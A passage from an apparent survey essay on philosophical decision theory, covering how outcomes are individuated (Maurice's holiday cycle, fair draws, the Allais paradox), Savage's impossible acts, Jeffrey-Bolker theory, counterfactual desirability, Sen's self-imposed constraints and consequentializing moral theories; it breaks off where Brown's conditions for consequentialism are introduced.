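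Filipović accepts that people have such preferences and can report them, but thinks the test is too easy to pass. Herb might well say that Fiat shares bought in preference to Renault are better than Volkswagen shares, and better than Fiat shares bought in preference to Volkswagen. His preferences would then count as rational, though they look as circular as before.

This objection depends on whether Herb cares only about returns. If he does, he has no reason to prefer Fᵣ to Fᵥ, which pay the same, so he should say he is indifferent, and he then fails the test. If he insists on the preference, he cares about something besides money, and it is less clear that he is irrational, since he may just have an odd taste. Filipović replies that we can stipulate that Herb has all the preferences he needs, and that a theory that then counts him as rational has too little content. A committed Humean would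 accept that he is rational. Dreier's test can identify people who have misunderstood or overlooked their own preferences, but it cannot rule out a strange taste that someone holds consistently.

Mamou objects that the test gives the wrong answer about a woman, Mauricette. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome because being in Italy makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. She has the same cycle as Maurice, and her reasons seem just as good. Yet she probably does not prefer Hᵣ to M, since we have no reason to think that turning down Rome makes home more attractive to her than skiing. Mamou concludes that passing Dreier's test is not necessary for rationality.

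The test works for Mauricette if we split the outcome of going to Rome, rather than that of staying at home, in two. Let Rₕ be going to Rome when she could have stayed at home, and Rₘ going there when the alternative was mountaineering. Her ranking is then Rₘ ≻ M ≻ H ≻ Rₕ, and she can confirm that a visit to Rome without homesickness would be better than staying at home. Mamou anticipates this kind of repair, but objects that an agent would have to examine all her preferences of this sort before she could call herself rational. That demand is heavy if it applies before every decision, but it seems reasonable if it applies only when somebody points out a cycle.

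Mamou's other character, Alanis, is like Mauricette but also prefers Hᵣ to M, because her relief at not being homesick in Rome is worth more to her than skiing. She passes the original test, but Mamou objects that the test does not identify what really motivates her. This is a weaker counterexample because Alanis does not seem to be irrational, and she would have to be to show that passing is not sufficient for rationality.

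Dreier's approach works equally well for a fair draw. We can ask the mother whether she would rather Anna got the treat by winning a fair toss or by being picked. She cannot choose to have Anna win a fair toss, since the coin might land for Ben, but she can say which she would like better. If she sees no difference in Anna's case or in Ben's, her preference for the coin still violates independence. If she does see a difference, Dreier permits her preference for the coin without asking whether the children have claims. He would also permit someone to prefer a coin toss between two umbrellas, if she really values the toss.

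Baccelli and Mongin prefer this principle to its rivals but doubt that we can always get the evidence it needs. We have to establish both that the agent draws the theorist's distinction and that she ranks the outcomes as the theorist supposes. A guest may recognise that taking the smaller cake would be polite but not care. Asking the agent is practical in simple cases such as Sen's, but less so for the Allais paradox, where the theorist constructs the table of outcomes with and without regret and the chooser may not even understand it. If she says that she would have regretted the gamble, her answer fits several descriptions of the outcomes. When asking is impractical, Baccelli and Mongin suggest a limited use for Broome's principle, in which we may charitably attribute to the agent a preference that would make sense of her choices, using only the thin sense of rationality.

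### Desired properties

Pettit (1991), in *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology*, explains our preferences by the properties of outcomes. Mamou illustrates this with John, who wants to go to the cinema, although this would disappoint his mother, who hopes to spend the evening with him. The outing has one property that John desires and another that he does not. Pettit thinks that decision theory leaves such properties out because it starts with attitudes to whole outcomes, and that it therefore depends on everyday psychology to determine which outcomes are the same. Buchak's version of Pettit's rule distinguishes two outcomes if and only if they differ in properties that the agent desires or wants to avoid.

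Maurice wants to avoid cowardice, and Mauricette wants to avoid homesickness. The rule splits home into two outcomes for Maurice, and Rome into two for Mauricette, without requiring us to consider impossible choices. Unlike a menu tag, a property can also apply to new cases. Suppose Maurice may choose freely among home, Rome and mountaineering. The labels Hᵣ and Hₘ were defined for pairs, so they do not settle what staying at home is now worth to him. But he would still be turning down the mountains, so if he minds cowardice, home comes last and he should go to Rome. If he stayed at home, we would have reason to doubt his explanation.

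Baccelli and Mongin question whether Pettit's rule is a separate principle. The properties an agent desires are her reasons for her preferences, so a theorist who looks for either should arrive at the same description. The two rules can differ when the desired properties offset each other. If an agent is indifferent between a cheap holiday in the rain and an expensive one in the sun, only Pettit's rule counts them as different, though this hardly affects the ranking because both get the same utility. Pettit's rule is perhaps more useful as advice to look for evidence in the agent's other choices, which the same property should also explain. A mother who says she values equal chances should also care about them when her children argue over the front seat of the car, not only when there is a treat.

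If Herb desires only returns, Fᵣ and Fᵥ are the same outcome and he is irrational. If he wants to avoid shares that are next to Volkswagen on a list, the rule permits his preferences. Filipović considers excluding purely relational properties like this one, but thinks Herb could get around the ban by saying, for example, that Italian shares will do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War.

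That reply changes the problem, because Herb is now making a prediction. If he ranks shares by expected return and expects 6% from Fiat, 5% from Renault and 4% from Volkswagen, he cannot also expect Fiat to do worse than Volkswagen. Splitting Fiat into Fᵣ and Fᵥ does not help, since both are the same share in the same company. His estimate could reasonably change if he learned something about Fiat from the offer itself, as Sen's agent learned something about her acquaintance from the offer of cocaine. Otherwise his beliefs are inconsistent, and even a moderate Humean can criticise them.

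### Mamou's separate theory of description

Mamou defends moderate Humeanism by limiting what it covers. On his relevance claim, described earlier, decision theory assumes that a problem's description already includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can say that H, R and M are a complete description, in which case his preferences are irrational, or that a complete description distinguishes Hᵣ from Hₘ, in which case they are not irrational. He cannot say both. Decision theory can be used to assess his preferences under either description, but not to choose between the descriptions. Moderate Humeanism is likewise a view about preferences under a given description. Mamou concludes that it neither permits nor forbids redescription, and that step 6 of Broome's argument is false.

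Mamou proposes using a separate theory of representation to decide which descriptions are acceptable. If we used one theory to assess both descriptions and choices, he argues, we could not tell whether an agent had described her problem badly or had described it correctly and then chosen badly. He concedes that Broome's challenge might return in the new theory. A rule that barred Herb from distinguishing Fᵣ from Fᵥ, although he cares about the difference, would still be a rule about what he may reasonably care about. Mamou has therefore shown that Broome's argument does not refute moderate Humeanism within decision theory, but he has not shown that a Humean can do without such rules.

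Filipović argues that if the agent decides what is relevant, she will hardly ever be irrational, because she uses the same interests to divide up the outcomes and to rank them. Whenever she ranks one outcome in two different places, she has some reason for the difference, and she can use that reason to split the outcome in two. He calls this double evaluation. It is a serious problem for an agent who has a reason for every preference, but people can also make mistakes by their own standards. Someone who preferred to save 200 people for certain, and then rejected an option under which 400 of the 600 would die, may admit on reflection that she does not care how the options were worded. She then cannot use Mamou's claim as an excuse. Similarly, the mother may use the coin if the fairness of the draw matters to her, but she must keep fairness in the description when she considers other draws.

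A different decision theory might seem to avoid the problem. In Richard Jeffrey's theory, the objects of preference are propositions, and the desirability of a proposition is the average over the ways it could be true. If C is the proposition that Maurice looks like a coward,

Des(H) = Des(H and C) × P(C given H) + Des(H and not C) × P(not C given H).

The formula gives the same value for H however finely we divide it, but redescription can still affect Maurice's choices. Suppose staying at home is worth 10 without cowardice and 1 with it, while Rome is worth 7 and mountaineering 4. If Maurice thinks there is an even chance that staying at home would make him look like a coward, then Des(H) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5. Home comes between Rome and mountaineering, and there is no cycle. But when he faces a particular choice, he knows which alternative he would be turning down. Home is worth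 10 if the alternative is Rome, and 1 if it is mountaineering. Mamou argues that Jeffrey's theory does not forbid him from comparing the options this way. An objector could insist that Maurice should take an offer of "staying at home" to mean only that, but Mamou thinks this is a requirement about understanding words, not about rationality.

A theory of representation would also need to say what an agent's options are. Maurice could presumably book a mountaineering trip even when a friend mentions only Rome. If that counts as an option, staying at home is cowardly in that case too, and the distinction between Hᵣ and Hₘ disappears. *Options as mentalia*, a conference abstract from 2026, discusses what makes something an option. According to the abstract, theories of choice usually start from a well-defined set of options, and there is little philosophical work on how such sets arise.

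In *On the Individuation of Choice Options*, Fumagalli (2020) lists further worries about redescription. Besides making decision theory trivial, redescription might make the theory unfalsifiable or internally incoherent, or demand too much of the theorists who apply it. Filipović sees little difference between Fumagalli's answers and those of Broome and Mamou.

### A demand for worked-out theories

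Baccelli and Mongin think that all these principles are applied too early, to redescriptions that nobody has properly developed. A redescription may be incomplete, like the Allais table with regret in only some of its cells. It may also be unconnected to existing work in decision theory on the feelings it mentions. They therefore ask for a theoretical expansion, a formal model of the motive that applies to the whole problem. Under the expanded theory, the axiom should also require the puzzling choice, given the agent's other choices. They compare this with scientific explanation, where a law explains an event only if the event follows from it. The existing theories they tried met this standard imperfectly for Sen's menus and not at all for the Allais paradox.

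We can sketch an expansion for Maurice using the same numbers as before. Home is worth 10, Rome 7 and mountaineering 4, and the value of staying home falls by c if he could have gone mountaineering. He prefers mountaineering to home only if 4 > 10 − c, so c must be greater than 6. This model covers every menu of the three holidays and rules out some choices, such as mountaineering when Rome is available. But transitivity does not require the choice that made Maurice puzzling, because Hᵣ ≻ R and R ≻ M imply only that Hᵣ ≻ M. He can still rank M and Hₘ either way. By Baccelli and Mongin's standard, the defence of transitivity is still trivial.

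The earlier formula for biased coins expands the idea of a fair draw in a similar way, and there too the result follows from the formula without relying on independence.

Developing a theory shows what a motive commits an agent to, but not whether she has the motive or whether it is a good one. Someone could write a precise model of Herb's hatred of Fiat next to Volkswagen. Baccelli and Mongin's demand is therefore best seen as an addition to a principle such as Dreier's, not a replacement for it.

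### Keeping outcomes coarse

Filipović would describe outcomes as things that someone can choose, exchange and end up with, regardless of which other options they turned down. Staying at home is then a single outcome, and cowardice is part of Maurice's reasoning about it. On this view, Maurice does violate transitivity, but Filipović thinks Maurice may still be rational, because transitivity is not a requirement of rationality in every domain.

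He supports this with the money pump. Suppose Maurice has a mountaineering trip booked. He pays a small fee to exchange it for Rome and another to exchange Rome for staying at home. The dealer then offers him mountaineering again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays a third fee to get his original trip back. His preferences over finely described outcomes are transitive, but he has still lost three fees. Broome replies that the dealer has cheated, as if he had stolen Maurice's shirt and sold it back to him. Filipović answers that the dealer has no secret knowledge and uses only Maurice's own preferences.

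Broome's comparison seems a fair account of why Maurice loses. With the numbers above, the dealer's last offer reduces the value of staying at home from 10 to 1 before any money changes hands, and Maurice would have paid to avoid hearing it. But Filipović is right that the money pump then cannot justify transitivity for finely described outcomes, because agents with transitive preferences can lose money in the same way. He also cites a review of more than 100 studies by Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig, which found no evidence that people who violate the axioms are exploited like this. Someone with cyclic preferences can avoid the trap by taking the first option that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing.

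Coarse outcomes can include some history. Filipović accepts an example from Dreier in which 100 stolen dollars differ from 100 dollars received as a gift, because the difference does not depend on what else the agent could have chosen. By the same reasoning, a treat that Anna won in a fair draw might differ from one her mother gave her. If so, the mother could satisfy the axioms by redescribing her outcomes, but Maurice could not.

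The earlier objection to treating material goods as the default outcomes applies here too. Schwarz thinks that economists' utility functions often misrepresent people's values, because they let someone prefer an apple to a banana but don't let them care about what is left for others. Filipović could reply that he lets Maurice care about cowardice and only keeps it out of the outcome. But then no utility function over Maurice's three holidays can represent what he wants.

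Filipović also has to say where transitivity applies. He suggests that agents may have cyclic preferences when they compare options by several characteristics, some of which matter only in particular pairings. He calls this a brief draft and looks to work such as Gigerenzer's, which judges rules of choice by how well they perform in a given environment. Performance is easy to measure for shares, so a Herb who wants only a higher return may reasonably be criticised. It is much harder to measure for Maurice's holiday, or for a Herb who sincerely minds the pairing. To excuse Maurice but not Herb, Filipović would need an account of which pairings give someone a good reason to change his mind, and Broome introduced justifiers to provide one.

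## The problem of impossible acts, and decision theories that avoid it

If "Anna receives the treat after a fair draw" and "Anna receives the treat because her mother picked her" count as different outcomes, by Broome's test or Dreier's, the sure-thing principle no longer conflicts with the mother's preference for tossing a coin. But Savage's theorem also assumes that the agent ranks every function from states to outcomes, whether or not anyone could carry it out. Broome calls this the rectangular field assumption, and describing outcomes more finely makes it much harder to accept.

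### Why Savage needs acts that nobody can perform

Savage's omelet table has two states and six different outcomes, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to assign an outcome to each state. The cook can perform only three of them. One of the other 33 yields a six-egg omelet whether the sixth egg is good or rotten. This is called a constant act because it has the same outcome in every state.

Savage needs constant acts because his agent ranks acts, not outcomes. She counts as preferring outcome x to outcome y if she prefers the act that yields x in every state to the act that yields y in every state. He needs other artificial acts to measure her beliefs. To find out which of two events she thinks more likely, he asks which of two bets she prefers. Both bets have the same pair of prizes, but one gives the better prize if the first event happens, and the other gives it if the second event happens. If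 she prefers the first bet, she thinks the first event more likely. This method requires that any prize can be attached to any event.

Some of these bets are impossible only because of how the world works. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) gives the example of a bet that yields fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. No coin controls the weather, but we can imagine one that does. Outcomes that mention a fair draw create a worse problem. Suppose that Anna's school has a spare theatre ticket, and her mother does not know whether the school will hold a draw for it or pick Anna without one.

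| Act | The school holds a fair draw and Anna wins | The school picks Anna without a draw |
|---|---|---|
| Let Anna accept the ticket | gets it after a fair draw | gets it without a draw |
| Constant act | gets it after a fair draw | gets it after a fair draw |

In the last cell, Anna wins a draw that never took place. There are four possible functions from two states to two outcomes, and the two missing from the table also contain contradictions. The same problem arises with the mother's own coin. Savage's theory requires an act that yields "Anna receives the treat after a fair draw" on both heads and tails, but if Anna gets the treat however the coin lands, the draw is not fair.

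### Finer outcomes leave fewer possible acts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an internal tension in Savage's framework. The sure-thing principle is plausible only if outcomes cover everything the agent cares about, including what might have happened instead. But each detail we add to an outcome can limit the states in which it could occur.

The shopper choosing between lemonade and cocoa shows how quickly impossible acts multiply. If the outcomes are just the two drinks and the states are hot and cold weather, there are four functions from states to outcomes, and she could carry out all of them. Once the outcomes mention the weather, there are four outcomes and 4 × 4 = 16 functions. Only the original four are possible, because the other 12 have her drinking something "in hot weather" on a cold day, or the reverse. With three kinds of weather, only one function in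 27 is possible.

Impossible acts also affect the complaint that redescription makes the axioms vacuous. In the Allais problem, the zero on ticket 1 of gamble 1 became "nothing, after turning down a certain 2,400 dollars". An agent who ranks every function must also rank gamble 3*, a version of gamble 3 with that outcome on ticket 1. The sure-thing principle does still restrict her, but only through this gamble, which nobody could offer because the alternative to gamble 3 offers no certain prize. She prefers gamble 2 to the redescribed gamble 1, so she must prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3*. She also prefers gamble 3 to gamble 4, so by transitivity she must prefer gamble 3 to gamble 3*. She must therefore think it worse to win nothing after turning down a certain prize.

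If we removed the impossible acts, the remaining preferences would be too sparse for Savage's axioms to yield his theorem. The table shows what would be lost in the shopper's case, using two versions of her beliefs and utilities.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of hot weather | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Utility of lemonade in hot weather | 8 | 5 |
| Utility of cocoa in hot weather | 2 | 1.25 |
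| Utility of lemonade in cold weather | 2 | 5 |
| Utility of cocoa in cold weather | 6 | 15 |

Both versions give each of her four possible acts the same expected utility. For example, the expected utility of lemonade if it is hot and cocoa if it is cold is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 in the first version and 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 in the second. We therefore cannot tell from her choices whether she expects hot weather. We could tell if we were able to offer her an impossible act, such as "lemonade in hot weather" on a cold day. In the first version she would prefer it to cocoa in cold weather, because 8 is more than 6, but in the second she would prefer the cocoa, because 15 is more than 5.

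The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* cite the philosopher James Joyce as among those who consider nonsensical acts the main problem with Savage's result, but Dreier has argued that the problem is not so important. His test for Maurice suggests one reason, which is that people can evidently have preferences between options that nobody could offer them.

This helps with constant acts if we use them only to rank outcomes. The mother can judge that winning a fair draw is better than being picked without imagining that Anna wins in every state. It helps less with the bets that measure beliefs, because to rank some of them she would have to value a fair draw on the condition that there is no draw, which she cannot imagine.

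### The Bolker-Jeffrey theory

Richard Jeffrey's theory, which Mamou applied to Maurice, treats acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, such as "it rains" or "I go for a swim". An act is a proposition that the agent can make true. The theory has no impossible acts because it does not build acts out of separate states and outcomes. We can think of a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms in 1966.

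If A₁, …, Aₙ are all the ways in which A could be true, and no two of them can be true together, the desirability of A is

Des(A) = Σ Des(Aᵢ) × P(Aᵢ given A).

One of Savage's examples of an outcome is a refreshing swim with friends. Broome objects that a swimmer might get cramp, and that a swimmer with cramp might drown, so the value of the swim depends on how likely these things are. Suppose that a swim without cramp is worth 10, surviving a cramp is worth 0 and drowning is worth −1,000. The swimmer thinks she has a 0.1 chance of cramp and, if she gets it, a 0.01 chance of drowning. Then

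Des(swim with cramp) = 0.01 × (−1,000) + 0.99 × 0 = −10

Des(swim) = 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 10 = 8.

Considering all three endings at once gives the same answer, since 0.001 × (−1,000) + 0.099 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. In Bolker's version, we can divide every proposition further, so there is no final layer of outcomes whose values don't depend on probabilities.

In Jeffrey's theory, an agent combines propositions with "or" and keeps the probability she actually gives each one, so she never has to imagine that a coin controls the weather. The theory also leaves contradictions, such as "Nobody holds a draw and Anna wins a fair draw", out of the ranking.

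Bolker requires the ranking to be complete, transitive and continuous, and adds two axioms. Under one of them, averaging, if A and B cannot both be true and the agent prefers A to B, "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If she is indifferent between A and B, "A or B" is equally good. Averaging is much weaker than independence, which covers mixtures with any probabilities. The theory also does not include the sure-thing principle, because an act may change the probability of a state, as smoking changes the chance of a long life, so a shared outcome can count for more under one act than under another.

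The other axiom, impartiality, concerns a test for equal probability. Suppose that A and B are equally good, that C is better, and that no two of them can be true together. If "A or C" is as good as "B or C", then A and B must be equally probable. If A were more probable than B, C would be less likely given "A or C" than given "B or C", so "A or C" would be worse. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result whichever C we use. Jeffrey admitted that the axiom "is there because we need it". Broome thinks the same is true of Savage's axiom P4, which concerns bets with prizes of different sizes.

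### What the theory gives up

Savage's theorem yields a single probability function, but Bolker's does not. Suppose an agent gives a sunny weekend a probability of 0.4 and a desirability of 3, and a rainy weekend a probability of 0.6 and a desirability of −2, so that the average is 0. On a scale with this zero, Bolker proved that we can replace her numbers with

P′(A) = P(A) × [1 + c Des(A)]

Des′(A) = a Des(A) / [1 + c Des(A)]

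and still represent the same preferences. Here a is any positive number, and c is any number that keeps 1 + c Des(A) above zero for every proposition. The table uses a = 1 and c = 0.2, which is allowed if nothing on her scale is worth −5 or less.

| Weekend | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.4 | 3 | 0.64 | 1.88 |
| Rainy | 0.6 | −2 | 0.36 | −3.33 |

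She thinks rain more likely under the original numbers and sun more likely under the new ones. Her preferences among propositions don't determine which set of numbers is right. Other theories narrow down probabilities further because they also use preferences between gambles that may be impossible. The shopper's probabilities likewise became uncertain when we removed her impossible acts.

There are several ways to restore uniqueness. Bolker showed that probabilities are unique if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, but Mongin and Baccelli find this condition artificial in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (2020). Joyce adds a separate ranking of propositions by how probable the agent thinks they are. He thinks preferences alone should not determine someone's beliefs. In 1998, Richard Bradley extended the theory to conditionals, such as "if it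 is sunny, I will go out", and obtained uniqueness with some further axioms.

The theory also cannot accommodate propositions with a probability of zero. If A is better than B and B has a probability of zero, then "A or B" is worth exactly as much as A, but averaging requires it to be worth less. Mongin and Baccelli consider this a real drawback, because events with zero probability matter in game theory and in problems that unfold over time.

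The best-known objection to Jeffrey's theory concerns evidence and causes. Two selfish twins must each act nicely or nastily. They get 5 each if both are nice and 1 each if both are nasty. If only one is nasty, she gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Suppose each thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the other will act as she does. Then acting nicely has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and acting nastily has a desirability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Yet each twin would get more by acting nastily, whatever the other did. Broome accepts that this may be a good objection to the theory as a guide to decisions, but not as an account of how good a prospect is. Learning that she was going to act nicely would be good news for either twin, because the other would probably do the same. The judgement that a loss is less bad after a fair draw is also about how good something is.

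### The value of having had a chance

Jeffrey's theory can already distinguish "Anna receives it after a fair draw" from "Anna receives it" without requiring any impossible acts. In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) think this is not enough, because adding the word "fair" to an outcome does not explain what makes the draw fair. They therefore extend the theory to counterfactual propositions, which concern what would have happened if something else had been true. In *Desirability of Conditionals*, Stefánsson (2016) argues that the value of a counterfactual cannot be reduced to the value of facts.

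In one version of Diamond's example, two patients, Ann and Bob, have equal claims to a single kidney. If Bob gets the kidney because a coin landed heads, Ann still had a chance, since she would have got it if the coin had landed tails.

In Jeffrey's theory each possibility is a single possible world, while in the extended theory it is a list of worlds. The first is the actual world, and each of the others is the world that would have been actual if some supposition had been true. A proposition is a set of such lists, and utility depends on the whole list. For the kidney example, we need only what happens and what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. The desirabilities below are illustrative.

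| What happens | If the coin had landed the other way | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and Bob gets the kidney | Ann would have got it | 12 |
| Tails, and Ann gets the kidney | Bob would have got it | 12 |
| Heads, and Bob gets the kidney | Bob would have got it anyway | 10 |
| Tails, and Ann gets the kidney | Ann would have got it anyway | 10 |

As with the mother's treat, the toss is worth 12 and giving either patient the kidney outright is worth 10. This does not violate averaging, because the toss can turn out only in the first two ways. Bolker's theorem applies to sets of lists just as it does to sets of worlds, so someone with Diamond's preference can still maximise desirability.

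She is not maximising expected utility as Bradley and Stefánsson define it, because that requires separability. In a separable evaluation, an act's outcomes on heads and on tails contribute independently to its value, and we add up the contributions. The reverse of the toss in the table would give Ann the kidney on heads and Bob the kidney on tails. The two tosses contain the same four parts as the two outright gifts: Ann on heads, Ann on tails, Bob on heads and Bob on tails. If the evaluation were separable, the two tosses would therefore have the same total value as the two gifts. But the tosses are worth 12 each and the gifts 10 each.

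The economist Paul Samuelson defended separability in 1952 by arguing that because heads and tails cannot both come up, the result on one side should not affect the value of the other. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this argument supports a different principle, ethical actualism, which holds that only what actually happens matters. An agent could reject actualism and still have separable preferences if she cared about what would have happened but added its value to the rest. They show that expected utility theory requires both principles, and Diamond's preference violates both.

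Bradley and Stefánsson also argue that separability implausibly requires an agent to treat what would happen under one supposition as irrelevant to what would happen under another. Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize, and someone is about to open the first when she learns that she would win if she opened the second. She should conclude that the first box is empty, but that belief violates the requirement. They conclude that rationality does not require people to maximise expected utility.

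Their approach also covers the Allais choices, since winning nothing can be worse if the agent would have won something by choosing differently. They use counterfactuals for both cases, whereas Broome adds fairness to the outcomes in one and regret in the other. They concede this is only a partial explanation, because it does not say why people care about what might have been.

As with the mother's draw, the description must also include the coin's bias, which the counterfactual leaves out. In 2019, Stefánsson and Bradley extended Jeffrey's theory to propositions about chances. The value of a small increase in someone's chance can then depend on how large that chance already was.

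Bradley and Stefánsson say that their theory is not trivial, because preferences among all the propositions must satisfy Bolker's axioms. But these axioms restrict only how values combine, so an agent may care about any counterfactual. Herb, the stock picker, could value Fiat shares less whenever he would otherwise have bought Volkswagen. To exclude his preferences, we would still need a rule such as Broome's.

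In *Contra Counterfactism*, Hajek criticises a view of counterfactuals on which, if someone had tossed a coin a thousand times, there is an exact number of heads that would have come up. Hajek attributes versions of this view to Bradley and Stefánsson, among others. Bradley and Stefánsson do use a simple model with a similar implication, but they mention that a more general version avoids it. The kidney example seems fairly safe from this objection, because the allocation rule settles who would have got the kidney if the coin had landed tails.

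### Mongin and Baccelli's objections

Mongin and Baccelli doubt that Jeffrey's theory is a good standard for judging expected utility theory. They think Jeffrey's theory blurs the distinction between acts, states and outcomes without solving the problems the distinction causes. Bolker's conditions are also so specific that essentially only one mathematical structure satisfies them. Savage's theorem has several variants, including one for a finite number of states, so users can choose the version that suits their problem.

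They also object to the way Bradley derives expected utility within an enriched version of Jeffrey's theory. If an act leads to Cᵢ in state Sᵢ, its expected utility in his formula is

Σ Des(Sᵢ and Cᵢ) × P(Sᵢ).

The result can depend on which of the permitted sets of numbers we use. Suppose the agent with weekend plans values going out at 5 in the sun and −3 in the rain, and staying at home at 0 in either. With her original numbers, going out comes to 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−3) = 0.2, so it beats staying at home. The replacement numbers change 5 to 2.5 and −3 to −7.5. Going out now comes to 0.64 × 2.5 + 0.36 × (−7.5) = −1.1, so staying at home is better, even though both sets of numbers represent the same preferences among Jeffrey's propositions.

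Bradley's 1998 result offers a possible reply. If the agent also ranks conditional plans, such as going out if it is sunny and staying at home if it rains, and her ranking satisfies Bradley's further axioms, only one probability function fits. Joyce's ranking of probabilities would remove the problem too. Mongin and Baccelli acknowledge Joyce's remedy but object that it departs from the main tradition in decision theory, which derives beliefs from preferences alone. The objection is serious only for those who want to keep to that tradition.

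The objection does not affect the representation of Diamond's preference, because every permitted change of numbers preserves the ranking of propositions. If it is better under one permitted set of numbers for Bob to get the kidney when Ann had a chance, it is better under all of them. The objection matters more for Bradley and Stefánsson's comparison with expected utility theory, because whether a desirability function has the expected-utility form can depend on which numbers are used.

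Mongin and Baccelli agree that rationality does not require people to maximise expected utility, but they would rather show this with the theories that the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes inspired. Many of these, including Buchak's, have expected utility as a special case, so one can see exactly which restriction it adds. But not all of them can account for fair draws. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that in Buchak's theory a lottery is never worth more than its best prize, so her agent could not strictly prefer the toss to both outright gifts unless the draw counted as part of the outcomes.

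## Whether an enriched ranking explains an action or only reproduces it

Broome, Dreier, and Bradley and Stefánsson all assume that the mother who tosses a coin is ranking outcomes or propositions. She might instead be following a rule, such as "never pick between children with equal claims", and otherwise doing as she likes. An enriched ranking could then match everything she does without being her reason for doing it.

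### Ruling options out first

In his 1997 paper, Sen models such a person much as Bossert and Suzumura model the polite cake-eater. She sets aside the options she considers impermissible, then chooses the one she likes best from the rest. In Sen's model the constraint is self-imposed, because nobody else prevents her from choosing the options she sets aside.

One of Sen's examples is a worker who follows duty to the point of ruining her health. To apply the model to her, suppose she prefers shorter shifts but thinks it wrong to take the shortest one on offer. If she can work 8, 10 or 12 hours, her rule excludes 8 and she takes 10.

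Sen proves in Theorem 6.1 that for any single menu, some preference over the whole menu would lead to the same choice. We can construct one by keeping her ranking of the permissible options and putting the rest below them, which here gives 10 ≻ 12 ≻ 8. Sen calls this an "as if" preference, since she chooses as if she preferred ten hours to eight, though she doesn't.

Theorem 6.2 also shows that often no single preference reproduces her choices from every menu. If she can choose only between the 10-hour and 12-hour shifts, she takes the 12-hour shift, so the "as if" preference must now put 12 above 10. If she can choose only between 12 and 14, she takes 14. A rule that always excludes the same options is easier to represent. If she refused to work less than ten hours, the ranking 10 ≻ 12 ≻ 14 ≻ 8 would fit her choices from every menu with a shift of at least ten hours.

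An economist who took an "as if" preference as evidence of what is good for the worker would wrongly conclude that a 14-hour shift is better for her than a 12-hour one, and that a legal limit on working hours would harm her.

### A promise that would prevent five others from being broken

Philosophers who consequentialize a moral theory also replace a rule with a ranking of outcomes. Suppose Abe can stop five other people from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. Many people think he should keep his promise. But if we rank outcomes by the number of broken promises, one is better than five, and Abe should break his. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* uses a version with two other people.)

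The usual solution is to let the ranking depend on who is acting. If Abe counts breaking his own promise as ten times as bad as someone else breaking theirs, he assigns a badness of 10 to breaking it and only 5 to keeping it.

Making the ranking depend on the agent is not enough if the other five promises are also Abe's. Suppose he has promised to help a friend move house today, but unless he spends the day catching up on work, he will miss five appointments next week that he has promised to keep. Keeping today's promise then carries a penalty of 50. If he should still keep it, the ranking must depend on the time as well as the agent. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes the method as allowing both kinds of relativity. In the last row of the table, a promise that Abe is breaking at the present time counts as 100.

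| Ranking | Cost of breaking today's promise | Cost of keeping it, if the other five are other people's | Cost of keeping it, if the other five are Abe's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Relative to the agent | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Relative to the agent and the time | 100 | 5 | 50 |

The last ranking gives the intended verdict in both cases, but it makes Abe disagree with himself. The evening before, he isn't yet breaking any of the promises, so tomorrow's counts as 10 and the other five as 50. He therefore hopes he will break tomorrow's promise, but in the morning he thinks he should keep it. The mother avoided a similar reversal by including the history of the coin toss in the outcome. That doesn't help Abe, because the weight he gives to the promises changes overnight even though the description of what happens to them stays the same.

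### Why philosophers consequentialize

Some philosophers consequentialize because they find part of utilitarianism compelling. Daily Nous' *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism* describes the attractive part as ranking the possible worlds an agent could bring about and directing her to bring about the highest. Portmore wants to keep this idea but avoid utilitarianism's more disturbing verdicts. He interprets the ranking as what the agent ought to prefer, and argues that an agent named Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises. This gives Abe a reason to prefer other people breaking their promises to breaking his own.

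According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Dreier argues instead in *In Defense of Consequentializing* (2011) that the distinction between consequentialism and its rivals is unimportant, because every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts. The two differ only as a temperature in Celsius differs from the same temperature in Fahrenheit. We can usually construct the counterpart by ranking the outcome of every permissible act above the outcomes of the impermissible alternatives, much as in Sen's Theorem 6.1.

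The same trick can produce a Kantian theory with utilitarian verdicts, if we combine Kant's principle of respect for humanity with the assumption that an act shows respect exactly when it maximises pleasure. So being able to translate a theory into consequentialist terms is no evidence that consequentialism explains it.

Seth Lazar consequentializes his own non-consequentialist theory so that he can use decision theory to extend it to cases where the agent is uncertain. But a verdict about a case without uncertainty may not settle what to do when there is some. Suppose Abe should keep his promise even when breaking it would stop five other people from breaking theirs. If each of their promises has a weight of 1, any weight above 5 on Abe's own gives the right verdict. Now suppose an act would certainly stop one other person from breaking a promise, but carries a 10% chance that Abe will break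 his. With a weight of 6, the expected loss is 0.6, which is less than the 1 gained, so he should go ahead. With a weight of 60, the expected loss is 6, and he should not. To choose between the weights, we need to know how strong his reason for keeping the promise is, as well as what it requires in the original case.

### Theories that no single ranking fits

In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) proves that some theories have no consequentialist counterpart. On his definition, a theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of possible worlds such that the right acts are always those with the highest-ranked outcomes. He shows that this definition is equivalent to three conditions.

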